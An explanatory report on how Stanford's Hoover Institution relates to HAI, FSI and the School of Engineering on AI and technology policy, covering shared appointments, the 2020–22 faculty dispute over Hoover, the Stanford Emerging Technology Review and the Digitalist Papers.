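# The Hoover Institution's Relations with Stanford HAI, FSI and the School of Engineering on AI

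## The four institutions and the scholars they share

The Hoover Institution is a public policy research centre and archive at Stanford University in California. Herbert Hoover, a Stanford alumnus and later US president, founded it in 1919, and most observers call it conservative. Its fellows are best known for work on economics, war and government. Since the 2010s some have also worked on cyber security and later artificial intelligence, often with colleagues in three other parts of the university: the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI) and the School of Engineering.

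A Stanford scholar can hold posts in several units at once, and the four institutions often share people. Their cooperation on technology policy began with a few scholars who held several posts.

### What each institution does

Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state and former Stanford provost, directs Hoover. In 2019 her predecessor, Thomas Gilligan, told the Faculty Senate, Stanford's elected assembly of professors, that Hoover existed to keep its archives open and to generate policy ideas on prosperity, national security and democratic governance. Hoover then had 66 senior fellows, 45 research fellows and 80 visiting fellows, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate hears reports from Hoover Institution and Graduate School of Business*.

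HAI is a century younger. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and James Landay founded it in 2019 with John Etchemendy, another former provost. It funds AI research across the university, teaches executives and officials, and publishes the AI Index, a yearly compilation of data on AI. In May 2026 Stanford merged its data science initiative into HAI and kept the HAI name. Landay directs the merged institute and is also a professor in the School of Engineering. Donors funded much of HAI, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). They endowed professorships, fellowships and research grants, and the grants alone had reached $60 million by the merger. Companies also contribute. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) lists a corporate members programme and $2.5 million in Google computing credits, which the institute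 passed on to 48 professors in a single year.

The Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI), which dates from 1987, is Stanford's institute for international affairs. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, succeeded Michael McFaul, its director since 2015, on 1 January 2026. In FSI's announcement of the appointment, Stanford's dean of research, David Studdert, described the institute's purpose as "interdisciplinary, nonpartisan, policy-relevant research and training in international affairs". FSI also depends on gifts and is named after two donors, Bradford Freeman and Ronald Spogli.

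FSI's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) has a long history of nuclear talks with Russian and Chinese counterparts. One of its two co-directors comes from the social sciences and the other from science and engineering. FSI's Cyber Policy Center, now shared with the law school, studies how digital technology affects democracy, security and geopolitics.

Unlike the other three institutions, the School of Engineering is one of Stanford's seven schools. It dates from 1925, and its nine departments, including computer science and electrical engineering, teach degree students and hire professors. Jennifer Widom, a database researcher, has been dean since March 2017. The names of the school's chairs give some idea of where its gifts come from. The heads of computer science, electrical engineering and mechanical engineering hold posts named after Tencent, Fortinet and Robert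 Bosch, according to the Stanford School of Engineering's *Dean’s Office*.

### How Hoover differs from an ordinary Stanford institute

Hoover belongs to Stanford, and Rice reports to the university's president. But Hoover also has its own Board of Overseers. Stanford's president and the chair of its trustees are ex officio members, and most of the other members are business people and donors. The annual report of the Hoover Institution (2025) lists the media owner Rupert Murdoch, the conservative donor Rebekah Mercer and the software entrepreneur Thomas Siebel as members. It also lists Ronald Spogli, one of the two donors FSI is named after, who sits on the board's executive committee.

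Hoover also states an outlook in its mission statement, which refers to limited government and private enterprise. Rice has defended these as a set of values and not a party programme. FSI, by contrast, presents itself as nonpartisan. Stanford's professors argued over that difference from 2020 to 2022.

Rice told the Faculty Senate in January 2021 that Hoover got less than 2 per cent of its operating budget from Stanford, mostly to support its buildings, according to Stanford University's *Stanford’s relationship to the Hoover Institution highlights Faculty Senate discussion* (2021). The share looks higher now, though still small. In the year to August 2025, Hoover took in $111.4 million, including $54.0 million from gifts, $47.4 million from its endowment and just under $5.0 million, or about 4 per cent, from Stanford. Rice may have been counting differently; the 2025 figure includes support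 for the library and archives. Hoover spent $130 million that year and covered the gap with reserves and money it had raised earlier.

Hoover funds itself, but it is not fully independent of Stanford financially. The university invests Hoover's endowment, which stood at $921 million in August 2025, and Stanford's trustees set the rate at which Hoover may draw on it.

The sharpest difference is in who counts as faculty. Stanford's provost can designate a policy institute, which allows it to appoint senior fellows who are full members of the professoriate and of the Academic Council, the body of professors that elects the Faculty Senate. *Appointments, Reappointments and Promotions in the Professoriate*, a chapter of Stanford's faculty handbook, lists FSI and HAI as designated institutes, but not Hoover. A candidate for senior fellow at FSI who has no department goes through a review much like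 the one for tenure, involving the provost and a faculty advisory board. Hoover appoints fellows through its own four-step process, and those without another qualifying Stanford post are not members of the professoriate.

### What a second post gives a scholar

That rule makes second posts valuable, and Stanford has two main kinds. One is the joint appointment, for someone who makes a major, continuing contribution to two or more units. The scholar votes in each unit, one unit is designated as primary, and the units often split the salary. A new joint appointment between an institute and a department requires a separate vote in favour from each.

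A courtesy appointment is a much smaller commitment. It recognises a scholar who helps a department in less formal ways. It gives the scholar a title at the same rank as their main post, and often a joint listing for their courses, but usually no money, space or vote.

The handbook's rules on joint appointments cover departments, schools and designated institutes, so Hoover's own procedures govern its half of any joint appointment. These appointments still give Stanford professors a say in running Hoover, because the senior fellows are the core of its governance. Provost Persis Drell told the Faculty Senate in October 2020 that Hoover had once been disjointed from the university, but that joint appointments over the previous decade had brought more and more members of the Academic Council into running it (Stanford University, 2020).

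In February 2022 Rice told the Faculty Senate that nearly two-thirds of Hoover's senior fellows held joint appointments with other Stanford schools and institutes. "So these are your faculty as well as your senior fellows," she said, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate details increased interaction with Hoover Institution, grading changes*. A year earlier she said that 66 per cent of them held tenure in Stanford departments. The two figures may well describe much the same group, but joint appointments and tenure are different measures, because a senior fellow of FSI can hold a joint post without having tenure anywhere.

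The two-thirds figure covers only senior fellows. If Hoover still had the 66 it had in 2019, that would be about 43 people, out of 191 fellows of all three kinds. The figure also includes posts in every school and institute at Stanford, from economics to medicine, so it doesn't show how many people Hoover shares with HAI, FSI or Engineering. It leaves out research fellows, some of whom also have a second Stanford post, including one who was there at the start of the cyber work.

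### Cyber policy and the boot camps

Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies American intelligence agencies, was already a senior fellow at Hoover when she became CISAC's social science co-director. She held that post from 2013 to 2018, according to *Amy Zegart*, a profile on the book-sharing site Literal. Kahl succeeded her. She also founded the Stanford Cyber Policy Program and was for a time Hoover's associate director for academic affairs, so for several years she helped run both an FSI centre and Hoover's academic side.

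Herbert Lin came to Stanford in January 2015 to join both CISAC and Hoover. CISAC made him its first senior research scholar for cyber policy and security, and Hoover made him a research fellow. He has a doctorate in physics and had spent more than two decades at the National Academies in Washington, where he ran studies on computing and public policy. Part of his job at Stanford, he said in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Herb Lin*, was to build connections on cyber policy with law, medicine, business and engineering.

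He and Zegart had started before he formally arrived. In August 2014 they brought two dozen senior congressional staffers to Stanford for a three-day cybersecurity boot camp taught by military, academic and industry experts. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, and Joe Sullivan of Facebook took part. Many of the staffers said it was their first chance to deal closely with the technology executives whose business their legislation would affect.

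Sources differ slightly on who ran the camp. FSI's account credits Lin and Zegart by name. In the Hoover Institution's *Decoding Cyber Threats* (2015), a recorded talk, Zegart described the camp as something Hoover had done over the previous two years and said it had already produced results in legislation. The published summary names no bill, so the claim about legislation is hard to assess. The organisers held posts at both Hoover and FSI, so the question of credit may not have seemed very important at the time.

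Three of Stanford's cyber ventures have similar names. The Stanford Cyber Initiative, a university-wide effort, began in November 2014 with $15 million from the Hewlett Foundation. The Stanford Cyber Policy Program was Zegart's, and Hoover produced the podcast *Cyberspectives* with it. The last was the Cyber Policy Center, which FSI set up in June 2019 under Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, and Dan Boneh, a cryptographer in the School of Engineering, according to the Center's *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021). It later became a joint initiative with the law school.

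It is safer to treat Zegart's programme as a forerunner of the Center than as the same body under a new name. The two had similar names, and the Center took up a subject that she and Lin had done much to establish at Stanford. But its founding directors were new, and much of its early work was on elections and social media, including its first major report, on the security of the 2020 US election. Some of the overlap with Hoover continued. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, was a visiting scholar at Hoover while he directed the Center's Internet Observatory, according to Craig Newmark Philanthropies' announcement of a gift to the Observatory.

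The 2014 cyber boot camp also has a later counterpart at HAI. In the 2021–22 academic year HAI brought 26 congressional staffers to campus for several days on AI, with sessions on international security, the future of work and health care, and visits to Stanford laboratories. HAI still runs the Congressional Boot Camp on AI. The format is very close to that of the 2014 camp, with the same audience, about the same number of people, and the same mix of scholars and Silicon Valley. HAI credits Russell Wald, then its head of policy, with creating the AI camp. Zegart joined HAI's leadership in 2023, after the first AI camp, so she did not bring the idea with her when she took that post. The resemblance makes it plausible that the cyber camp was the model, but does not prove it.

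### Zegart's posts today, and some others

Zegart now holds posts in four places. The table draws on two of her biographies, Stanford HAI's *Amy Zegart* and the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Amy Zegart*.

| Where | Title | What she does there |
|---|---|---|
| Hoover | Morris Arnold and Nona Jean Cox Senior Fellow | Leads the Technology Policy Accelerator, Hoover's programme on emerging technology and geopolitics, and a fellowship programme in national security |
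| HAI | Associate director and senior fellow | Helps lead the institute; writes policy briefs, such as one in 2025 on the researchers behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek |
| FSI | Senior fellow | Research, with an office at CISAC |
| Political science | Professor, by courtesy | Teaches about 100 students a year how new technologies are changing espionage |

She runs programmes at Hoover, but under the handbook's rules her fellowship there would not by itself make her a member of Stanford's professoriate. Her courtesy title gives her no vote in political science. She is a member of the faculty through her senior fellowships at FSI and HAI, because both are designated institutes. The arrangement gives Hoover a programme leader who is a full member of the university and gives HAI a specialist in national security.

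Lin still has a foot in both of his original camps. He is senior research scholar at CISAC and Hank J. Holland Fellow in Cyber Policy and Security at Hoover, and HAI lists him among its faculty on its own page, Stanford HAI's *Herbert Lin*. (Holland, whose name the fellowship bears, is one of Hoover's overseers.)

The School of Engineering shares Landay with HAI, which he directs, and Boneh with FSI, where he is faculty co-director of the Cyber Policy Center, a joint center with Stanford Law School. Engineering's most visible link with Hoover is a publication, the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, which the two produce with HAI.

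FSI's leadership has lost one personal link with Hoover. McFaul was both FSI's director and a Hoover senior fellow. The Stanford Daily's *Condoleezza Rice, Faculty Senate talk structure of Hoover, relationship with Stanford* (2021) reports that Rice cited him and Zegart, who had worked for the Obama and Clinton administrations, as evidence that Hoover's fellows did not all serve Republicans. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Colin H. Kahl* lists a courtesy professorship in political science and the direction of CISAC's programme on geopolitics, technology and governance among Kahl's titles, but no post at Hoover.

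## The faculty dispute over Hoover and the promise of closer work, 2020 to 2022

In September 2020 more than 100 Stanford professors asked the Faculty Senate to reconsider Hoover's place in the university. The dispute was about COVID-19 and partisanship, not AI, but founders of HAI took opposite sides. It ended with Rice promising closer ties between Hoover and Stanford's scientists and engineers.

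Ehsan (2020), in *Will calls to reevaluate Stanford’s relationship to Hoover have any impact?*, traced the complaint to 1959, when Herbert Hoover told Stanford's trustees that his institution must demonstrate the "evils of the doctrines of Karl Marx". In the 1980s more than 1,500 people, over 70 of them professors, petitioned for an inquiry into Stanford's relationship with Hoover. In 2007 about 4,000 people protested when Hoover made Donald Rumsfeld, the former defense secretary, a visiting fellow. Rice counted about 14 earlier faculty resolutions on Hoover and at least six committees.

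### The open letter and the condemnation of Atlas

Scott Atlas, a radiologist and Hoover senior fellow, joined the White House Coronavirus Task Force in August 2020. He questioned the value of masks and opposed lockdowns. In early September Philip Pizzo, a former dean of medicine, and 104 colleagues published a letter disputing his statements. A lawyer then gave them two days to withdraw it or face a defamation suit, but no suit followed, according to Stanford Magazine's *Says Who* (2021).

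David Palumbo-Liu, a professor of comparative literature, started a second letter about Hoover itself. It had more than 100 signatures by 23 September, when The Stanford Daily published *Over 100 faculty sign open letter* (2020), and eventually had 122. The signatories objected to Atlas and to Richard Epstein, a legal scholar at Hoover who had predicted in March that about 500 Americans would die of the virus; more than 230,000 had died by early November. They also objected to Hoover's mission statement, which opposes federal action except where local government or the people cannot act for themselves. In their view, an institution committed to that belief could not conduct open inquiry. They asked the Senate to discuss Hoover's relationship with Stanford but did not propose a specific remedy.

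On 15 November Atlas tweeted that people in Michigan should "rise up" against new public health restrictions. He said the next day that he had never meant violence. On 19 November the Faculty Senate condemned him, with 85 per cent in favour. The resolution listed six of his actions, including discouraging masks and damaging Stanford's academic standing, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate condemns COVID-19 actions of Hoover’s Scott Atlas*. Rice called the tweet "offensive" and said Atlas's views were at odds with Hoover's pandemic rules.

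David Spiegel, a psychiatry professor, wanted the university to go further and investigate sanctions, including dismissal. The Senate first agreed, with 59 per cent in favour, but then reversed its decision. Rob Reich, a political scientist who is now a senior fellow at HAI, had warned of opening a "Pandora's Box" of disciplinary demands, as The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate condemns Scott Atlas* (2020) reported.

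John Etchemendy, then HAI's co-director, objected to the condemnation. He said that Atlas had the right to make his statements as a private citizen, and that Stanford professors should not have fewer rights to speak than other people. Debra Satz, the dean of humanities and sciences, answered that free speech was not the only value at stake, and that the university also had to resist attacks on expertise.

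### The committee the critics wanted and the report they got

The Senate then held two meetings on Hoover. Rice spoke at the first, on 28 January 2021, and the critics presented their case at the second, on 11 February. Palumbo-Liu and Spiegel sponsored the critics' resolution with Joshua Landy, a professor of French and comparative literature, and Stephen Monismith, an environmental engineer.

They asked for a temporary faculty committee to make a "thorough and comprehensive review" of the relationship and report to the Senate. Their proposal described Hoover as an important part of Stanford and made no accusations. In History News Network's *A Tragic Day at the Senate*, Palumbo-Liu explained that the committee would have chosen what to investigate and that its recommendations would not have been binding, an arrangement he called a blank cheque.

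That freedom worked against the proposal, because many senators thought the committee's task was unclear. Some also feared that it would set Hoover and Stanford against each other or erode academic freedom. The sponsors probably didn't help their case by introducing a neutrally worded proposal with a slide show of Hoover fellows' offences. Drell said she was "left quite confused" about what they wanted.

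Etchemendy proposed an amendment that removed the committee and asked Drell and Rice to work on "increasing interaction between Hoover and the rest of the university" and report back by the end of the 2021–22 academic year. The amendment passed by a wide margin, according to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate votes to put University Provost, Hoover Director in charge* (2021). Monismith then added a requirement to consult faculty, which passed unanimously. Three-quarters of senators supported the final resolution.

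The compromise was a substantial change. A committee could have asked whether the relationship was sound, but Drell and Rice were instructed to make it closer, which both already favoured. Stanford University reported that Drell had told the Senate the previous October, "In a very real sense, 'they' are 'us'". Palumbo-Liu complained on Twitter that the Senate had put "the foxes in charge of the hen house".

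He also wrote that he and his colleagues had never expected to win and had wanted their case on the public record. The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, took this as an admission that the resolution was for show. His statement suggests that the sponsors wanted more than fact-finding, but they could have expected to lose the vote and still wanted the inquiry they asked for.

### The arguments against Hoover and for it

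The critics mainly accused Hoover of partisanship. Monismith contrasted Hoover's mission statement with FSI's website, which disclaimed ideological commitments. Palumbo-Liu accepted that many Hoover fellows did valuable research and teaching, including the late George Shultz, a former secretary of state. But he said partisanship had led others "out of the realm of fact, science and good faith argumentation", according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate seeks future report on increased collaboration*.

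Beyond the pandemic, the presenters cited fellows' statements on climate change and gender equality, and the historian Victor Davis Hanson's television remarks about the 2020 election.

They also charged that Hoover used Stanford's reputation without meeting its standards. Monismith told The Stanford Daily that Hoover's appointments do not go through the university-level review that professors face. Spiegel argued that the public can't easily tell a peer-reviewed finding from a fellow's remark on television, and attributes both to Stanford. He said the COVID-19 statements had done "real reputational damage".

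Drell and Marc Tessier-Lavigne, Stanford's president, replied by appealing to academic freedom. Drell said she received many demands to censure Stanford professors of all kinds. The university did not pass such judgements, and she thought it especially wrong to start with one side of politics. Tessier-Lavigne wanted any inquiry into scholars' conduct to cover the whole university. Drell pointed out in Stanford Magazine that many of Atlas's statements drew on work by two Stanford professors of medicine, Jay Bhattacharya and John Ioannidis.

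Defenders also argued that Stanford needed Hoover's views. Etchemendy, a lifelong Democrat, said the university was becoming intellectually homogeneous and that disagreement improved people's arguments. Russell Berman, a Hoover senior fellow and professor of comparative literature, said students rarely met a conservative professor. Rice used federal records to show that Hoover fellows had given equally to Democratic and Republican candidates in 2020. Among Stanford's faculty as a whole, the ratio was nine to one in favour of Democrats.

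On the mission statement, Rice said that other Stanford institutes had values too. Stanford's Clayman Institute pursues gender equity. The Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, a part of FSI where she had been an adjunct, openly promotes democracy. Both sides therefore used parts of FSI as examples.

Rice's donation figures are evidence against the claim that Hoover is a Republican club, but they don't address the complaint about what its fellows said on COVID-19. Those statements would be just as wrong coming from Democrats. The critics' evidence was also limited, because they had bad examples from an institution with well over 100 fellows but no measure of how typical those were. Pizzo reported dismay from colleagues around the world, while Berman said he knew of no evidence of reputational harm.

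Drell's point about joint appointments partly meets Monismith's objection, which still applies to fellows who are not also Stanford professors.

### Where people from HAI, FSI and Engineering stood

HAI's founders disagreed. James Landay, who now directs HAI, signed Palumbo-Liu's letter. Etchemendy spoke against condemning Atlas and wrote the amendment that removed the committee. He knew from experience how independent Hoover could be, because its director had appointed Rumsfeld in 2007 without first telling Etchemendy, who was then provost.

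About ten of the letter's signatories came from civil and environmental engineering, Monismith's field, and a few, including Landay, came from computer science. Stephen Stedman, a senior fellow at FSI, also signed. They all acted as individuals, and their signatures are weak evidence of how AI researchers in general regarded Hoover.

### What Drell and Rice reported in 2022

Drell and Rice returned to the Senate on 24 February 2022. The previous summer they had held three dinners for senators, former senators and Hoover senior fellows, and about 70 people attended. The guests discussed the responsibilities that come with academic freedom and how the two sides could work together. They agreed that debate on campus was less civil than it should be, and that students and professors were afraid to say what they thought in class. They wanted the dinners to continue, according to Stanford University.

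Rice said Hoover was fairly well known in the social sciences, business and law, "but scientists don't know us very well". She planned a Hoover Science Fellows Program for scholars whose work in science, technology or engineering had large implications for policy. She also promised student internships and a website that would separate evidence-based research from commentary, as The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate and Hoover work to repair relationship* (2022) reported.

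The website came closest to addressing the critics' concerns, since Spiegel had complained about that confusion. Neither Stanford's account of the meeting nor the Daily's mentions any change to the way Hoover vets its fellows.

### What became of the science fellows

Hoover did create the programme. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) introduced four science fellows, and a fifth person has since taken the title. The table compares their positions in that report with those on Hoover's staff page, *Technology Policy Accelerator*, in November 2026.

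| Scholar | Field | Hoover post in 2024 | Hoover post in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simone D'Amico | Autonomous spacecraft | Research fellow and science fellow | The same |
| Drew Endy | Bioengineering | Senior fellow and science fellow | Senior fellow by courtesy and science fellow |
| Norbert Holtkamp | Large physics facilities | Science fellow | Not on the page, which covers only one Hoover programme |
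| Allison Okamura | Robotics | Senior fellow and science fellow | Joint senior fellow |
| Russ Altman | Computing and AI in medicine | Not among the first four | Senior fellow by courtesy and science fellow |

The programme recruited scientists and engineers, as Rice had said it would, but it was never mainly about AI. Altman, a senior fellow at HAI who applies AI to medicine, has the clearest connection. Okamura is also affiliated with HAI.

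In 2021 Drell told Stanford Magazine that she would like to see Hoover senior fellows with joint appointments in Engineering or Medicine. Hoover now has at least two from Engineering, Okamura and the chip designer Mark Horowitz. Both hold fellowships named after Thomas Siebel, one of Hoover's overseers.

The dispute may have led to Hoover's later work on technology. The timing and stated aims are consistent with this. On 30 November 2022, nine months after the report to the Senate, Rice announced the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* with Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering. D'Amico, Endy and Okamura later joined its faculty council. Rice and Drell had both said they wanted closer ties with science and engineering.

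But the connection is an inference that nobody involved seems to have drawn in public. Rice gave another reason for the review, a need for "translation" between Silicon Valley and Washington, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2022). Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* (2023) traced the project to lunches Rice held for professors and a dinner at her house. Stanford University reported that China and technology were already among the research priorities she gave the Senate in January 2021, two weeks before the vote. She may well have done much the same without the Senate's request, though the request did commit her to it in public.

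### The Atlas censure after 2022

Stanford's professors came to call the 2020 condemnation a censure and kept arguing about it. On 11 April 2024 Jonathan Berk, a finance professor, moved to rescind it because Atlas had not had a proper chance to defend himself. The Senate sent the question to its Planning and Policy Board, according to Stanford University. The board's chair, Mary Beth Mudgett, reported in October that the Senate should condemn members of the university only rarely. *Only pleasant speech is protected at Stanford University*, a Stanford Daily opinion piece critical of the censure, stated that the board had unanimously found a lack of due process and that Atlas learned of the motion only after it had passed.

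The Senate nevertheless voted on 21 November 2024 to keep the censure, as Stanford University's *Faculty Senate upholds 2020 Scott Atlas censure, discusses school initiatives* (2024) reported. It had already asked a separate committee to consider whether the Senate should censure people at all. Amit Seru, a finance professor who also works on economic policy at Hoover, chaired that committee.

In October 2025 the Senate decided that it has no power to condemn or rebuke individuals, though it can still vote no confidence in senior leaders. Landay opposed the change, arguing that the Senate had proved it could restrain itself by using the power only twice in its history. Keith Winstein, a computer scientist, argued that a body able to praise people must also be able to condemn them. Sarah Heilshorn, another engineering professor, defended open disagreement and academic freedom. Richard Taylor,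 a mathematician, thought the change offered some protection because, if the government pressed Stanford to punish a colleague, the Senate could answer that it never does so, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes against power to condemn or rebuke* (2025).

The 2025 decision did not rescind the censure of Atlas. Stanford's Senate news up to mid-2026 lists no later vote on the censure, so it appears to stand, although the Senate now holds that it has no power to pass another.

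## Joint publications and experiments from 2023

The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (SETR), a Hoover-led report first published in November 2023, explains ten technologies, including AI, to officials and executives. Seventy-five professors contributed to it, less than two years after Rice promised to bring Hoover closer to Stanford's scientists. In 2024 Hoover scholars worked with colleagues from FSI's centres on a book of essays about AI and democracy and on an experiment with language models in a simulated military crisis.

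### How the review began and who runs it

Hoover and its partners have given several accounts of how the review began. Axios described the lunches and the dinner at Rice's house. In November 2022, the Hoover Institution said its 2021 conference, the Tech Track II Symposium, had shown the need for a single guide to Stanford's research and its consequences for policy.

The co-chairs gave a third account in the foreword to the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2023). Senior US officials had come to campus in 2022 and asked what they needed to know about emerging technologies at Stanford, but nobody had a good answer. The hosts gathered scholars for a day of briefings and found that many leading scientists and engineers there did not know one another.

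These accounts are compatible, and Hoover seems to have taken the first step. When Rice announced the review, Widom spoke of joining "Condi and her colleagues in this enterprise".

Rice, Widom and Zegart chair the review. John Taylor, a Hoover senior fellow and economics professor, was a fourth chair for the first two editions. Lin is director and editor in chief, and Martin Giles, a Hoover fellow, is managing editor. The review belongs to Hoover's Technology Policy Accelerator, and two of its three chairs and both editors are from Hoover.

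Scientists have input through a faculty council of ten, most of them engineers or computer scientists. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's introduction to the project, Stanford researchers contribute the science and Hoover's fellows the policy.

Hoover's descriptions of the review have not always included HAI. Its 2022 announcement presented the review as a venture with the School of Engineering, and the 2023 foreword added HAI as a third partner. In early 2025, a Hoover press release omitted HAI again, but Hoover's account of the Washington launch of that year's edition included it. The 2026 edition names all three. The omissions look more like loose drafting than a quarrel, since HAI's Fei-Fei Li has led the AI work from the start.

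FSI has never been a named partner in the review, although Zegart, Lin and faculty council member Dan Boneh all hold posts at FSI. Their titles vary with the occasion. Lin appeared as a CISAC scholar in The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023), but as a Hoover research fellow in the Hoover Institution's programme for the 2026 launch. All three bring FSI's expertise to the review, but FSI gets little of the credit.

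The advisory board of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review includes Eric Schmidt, the former defense secretary Robert Gates and Thomas Siebel, whom the review lists as head of C3.ai, an AI software company. Rice sits on C3.ai's board, according to her biography in the review's *Foreword* (2026). Her seat is a tie to an industry whose regulation the review discusses, though there is no sign that it has affected the text.

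### How a chapter is made

A tenured Stanford professor leads the work on each technology and gives a seminar on it to the other contributors and advisory board members. Postdoctoral scholars and students interview professors across the university and draft background material. Under the plan Hoover announced in 2022, council members also collect comments on a chapter's accuracy before it goes to print.

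For the first edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 18 postdoctoral scholars and 11 undergraduates conducted 75 interviews with professors from 30 departments. The third edition drew on more than 100 scholars from 40 departments and institutes. According to the Review's website, the editors published no 2024 edition because they were waiting for a new administration to take office in Washington. This suggests that they are writing for federal policymakers.

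Li leads the work on AI. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists her HAI co-founder Chris Manning and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science, as the two other contributors. The chapter begins with the basics, such as how models are trained and how much computing power that takes. It then covers recent developments, known weaknesses and likely next steps, and ends with policy.

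The policy section has seven parts, on work, regulation, national security, export controls, military use, talent and copyright. Much of it is descriptive. For instance, the contributors present both the case for letting American states experiment with their own laws and the complaint that differing state rules hamper business. On export controls, they describe a choice between holding rivals back, speeding up American innovation, and trying to do both.

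The contributors write that the United States is "eating its seed corn" because AI researchers are leaving universities for companies. Nearly 71 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, and about 20 per cent stayed in academia. The contributors also say that cuts in federal research funding and changes in immigration policy have made the problem worse.

All three named contributors are computer scientists, so any policy insight from Hoover's fellows here probably came through the editors, especially Lin.

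An annual report on AI also goes out of date quickly. The contributors were writing in September 2025, and stronger models have long since replaced the leading ones they mention, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their account of AI agents, which dwells on poor memory and a tendency to get stuck in loops, is outdated too. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who advises the project, warned in 2023 that a yearly report would not be enough, and the team has added briefings, podcasts and events.

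### The rule against recommendations

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) offers no specific policy recommendations. Its chairs write in the foreword that Washington is "littered with" reports whose recommendations events have overtaken, and that they want to inform rather than advocate. Contributors remain free to give their opinions elsewhere. The rule probably also helps a policy centre with a conservative reputation and an engineering school publish together without having to agree on policy, though the chairs do not mention this advantage.

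The chairs also call the review "a view from Stanford, not the view from Stanford". Contributors may disagree with parts of it, and their colleagues might well describe the same field differently. In 2023 the chairs said the report was meant to reflect the "best collective judgment" on the ten fields. By 2026 the wording had changed to "an informed judgment", which more fairly describes a chapter with three named contributors.

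Despite the rule against recommendations, the same foreword calls continued American leadership in science and technology essential and says it matters whether democracies or autocracies lead innovation. That is a political commitment, though one that both American parties share. The chairs don't take it to mean cutting China off, and they argue for scientific cooperation with China on common dangers, including accidents involving AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

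In one of its final chapters, on themes common to all ten fields, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review states that the United States "urgently needs" to improve science education, invest more in people and give skilled immigrants better ways to stay. It compares broad cuts in collaboration with foreign scientists to using a "meat axe" where a scalpel would do.

These are recommendations by any ordinary standard, but they aren't specific, since the text proposes no visa category or sum of money. The editors have therefore technically followed the rule, though a reader in Congress could easily tell which way to vote.

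The positions also suit a research university. The chairs want more federal money for basic research and say private investment cannot replace it. They may be right, but Stanford would be among the beneficiaries.

Hoover's own outlook is harder to find in the text. The review calls for more government spending and warns about the growing dominance of companies in AI research, positions that contrast with Hoover's mission statement. It offers little support for the charge of partisanship that professors made against Hoover in 2021.

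In December 2023, a few weeks after the first edition appeared, Rice told reporters at Stanford that regulation had a role, but she warned against regulating too soon and against limiting technologies that adversaries would not limit. She asked what kind of world would follow if "an authoritarian regime like China wins the transformative technologies race." In the 2025 press release, she said the United States needed to "run fast and hard" so that a democracy would win.

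The AI chapter does not make that argument. It describes the European Union's AI Act without attacking it, and it has several pages on bias, privacy, false outputs and other failings that people cite as reasons to regulate. One takeaway on the Hoover Institution's page for the review is that innovation can come too fast for people it might harm.

The rule has kept Rice's position on regulation out of the AI chapter. But she is the review's best-known advocate, and an official who hears her present it will also hear her views on regulation.

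### The 2026 launch and the review's reach

Rice, Widom and Zegart launched the third edition in the US Capitol on 28 January 2026 with Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican. Rice told the audience that the report "is not about policy recommendations", but also said that the United States needed to lead in these technologies.

Li and Mark Horowitz, who chairs electrical engineering, joined a panel at the launch event with Steven Koonin, a Hoover senior fellow. Li asked people not to be too negative about AI. Koonin said the threat from climate change was "nowhere near existential", according to the Hoover Institution. In 2021, critics had complained about fellows' statements on climate, among other things.

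Widom recalled that when she first discussed the project with officials in Washington two years earlier, about a third of their questions were about AI. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said, and urged the audience to read about biotechnology too.

It is unclear how many people read the review. The Hoover Institution's press release for the 2026 edition gives no figures for readers or downloads, but it lists briefings for officials in the White House, Congress, federal departments and the intelligence agencies, boot camps for congressional staff, and workshops with technology companies. In 2025 the team also met members of the National Security Council staff and made a podcast series with the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York.

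This is good evidence of access that few university reports get, but not of influence. Hoover has not pointed to a law or budget decision that the review changed, and such a claim would be hard to support anyway because the review makes no specific recommendations.

### The Digitalist Papers

*The Digitalist Papers*, a volume of 12 essays on AI and democracy, appeared on 24 September 2024. It was modelled on the *Federalist Papers*, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in support of the US Constitution.

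Four faculty co-chairs from different institutions led the project. Rice represented Hoover, and Nathaniel Persily represented the Cyber Policy Center. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research group within HAI, and Alex Pentland is an HAI fellow. The senior editor was Angela Aristidou, a management scholar at University College London who was visiting the Lab and HAI, according to Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024).

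Unlike SETR, the volume contained many recommendations, each its author's own. The economist John Cochrane, a Hoover senior fellow, argued that regulating AI, not AI itself, threatened democracy. He doubted that regulators had ever correctly predicted the social effects of a new technology, and thought rules should follow experience. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar and Hoover senior fellow, worried that AI companies' restrictions on what their models will write could quietly sway elections. He wanted models to do what the user asks.

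Other contributors wanted new public institutions. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School proposed protected forums for democratic deliberation. Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Audrey Tang drew on Taiwan's citizen assemblies to suggest how the public could help decide the future of AI.

The disagreements did not follow institutional lines. Persily, from the Cyber Policy Center, argued that panic about AI could damage trust in all media and do more harm than the occasional deepfake, a view fairly close to Cochrane's advice to relax.

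At the launch, Rice said she was in the "run hard and fast" camp and favored light regulation while people learn what the technology does. She also worried that large parts of America might have no influence over AI or access to it, the Hoover Institution reported.

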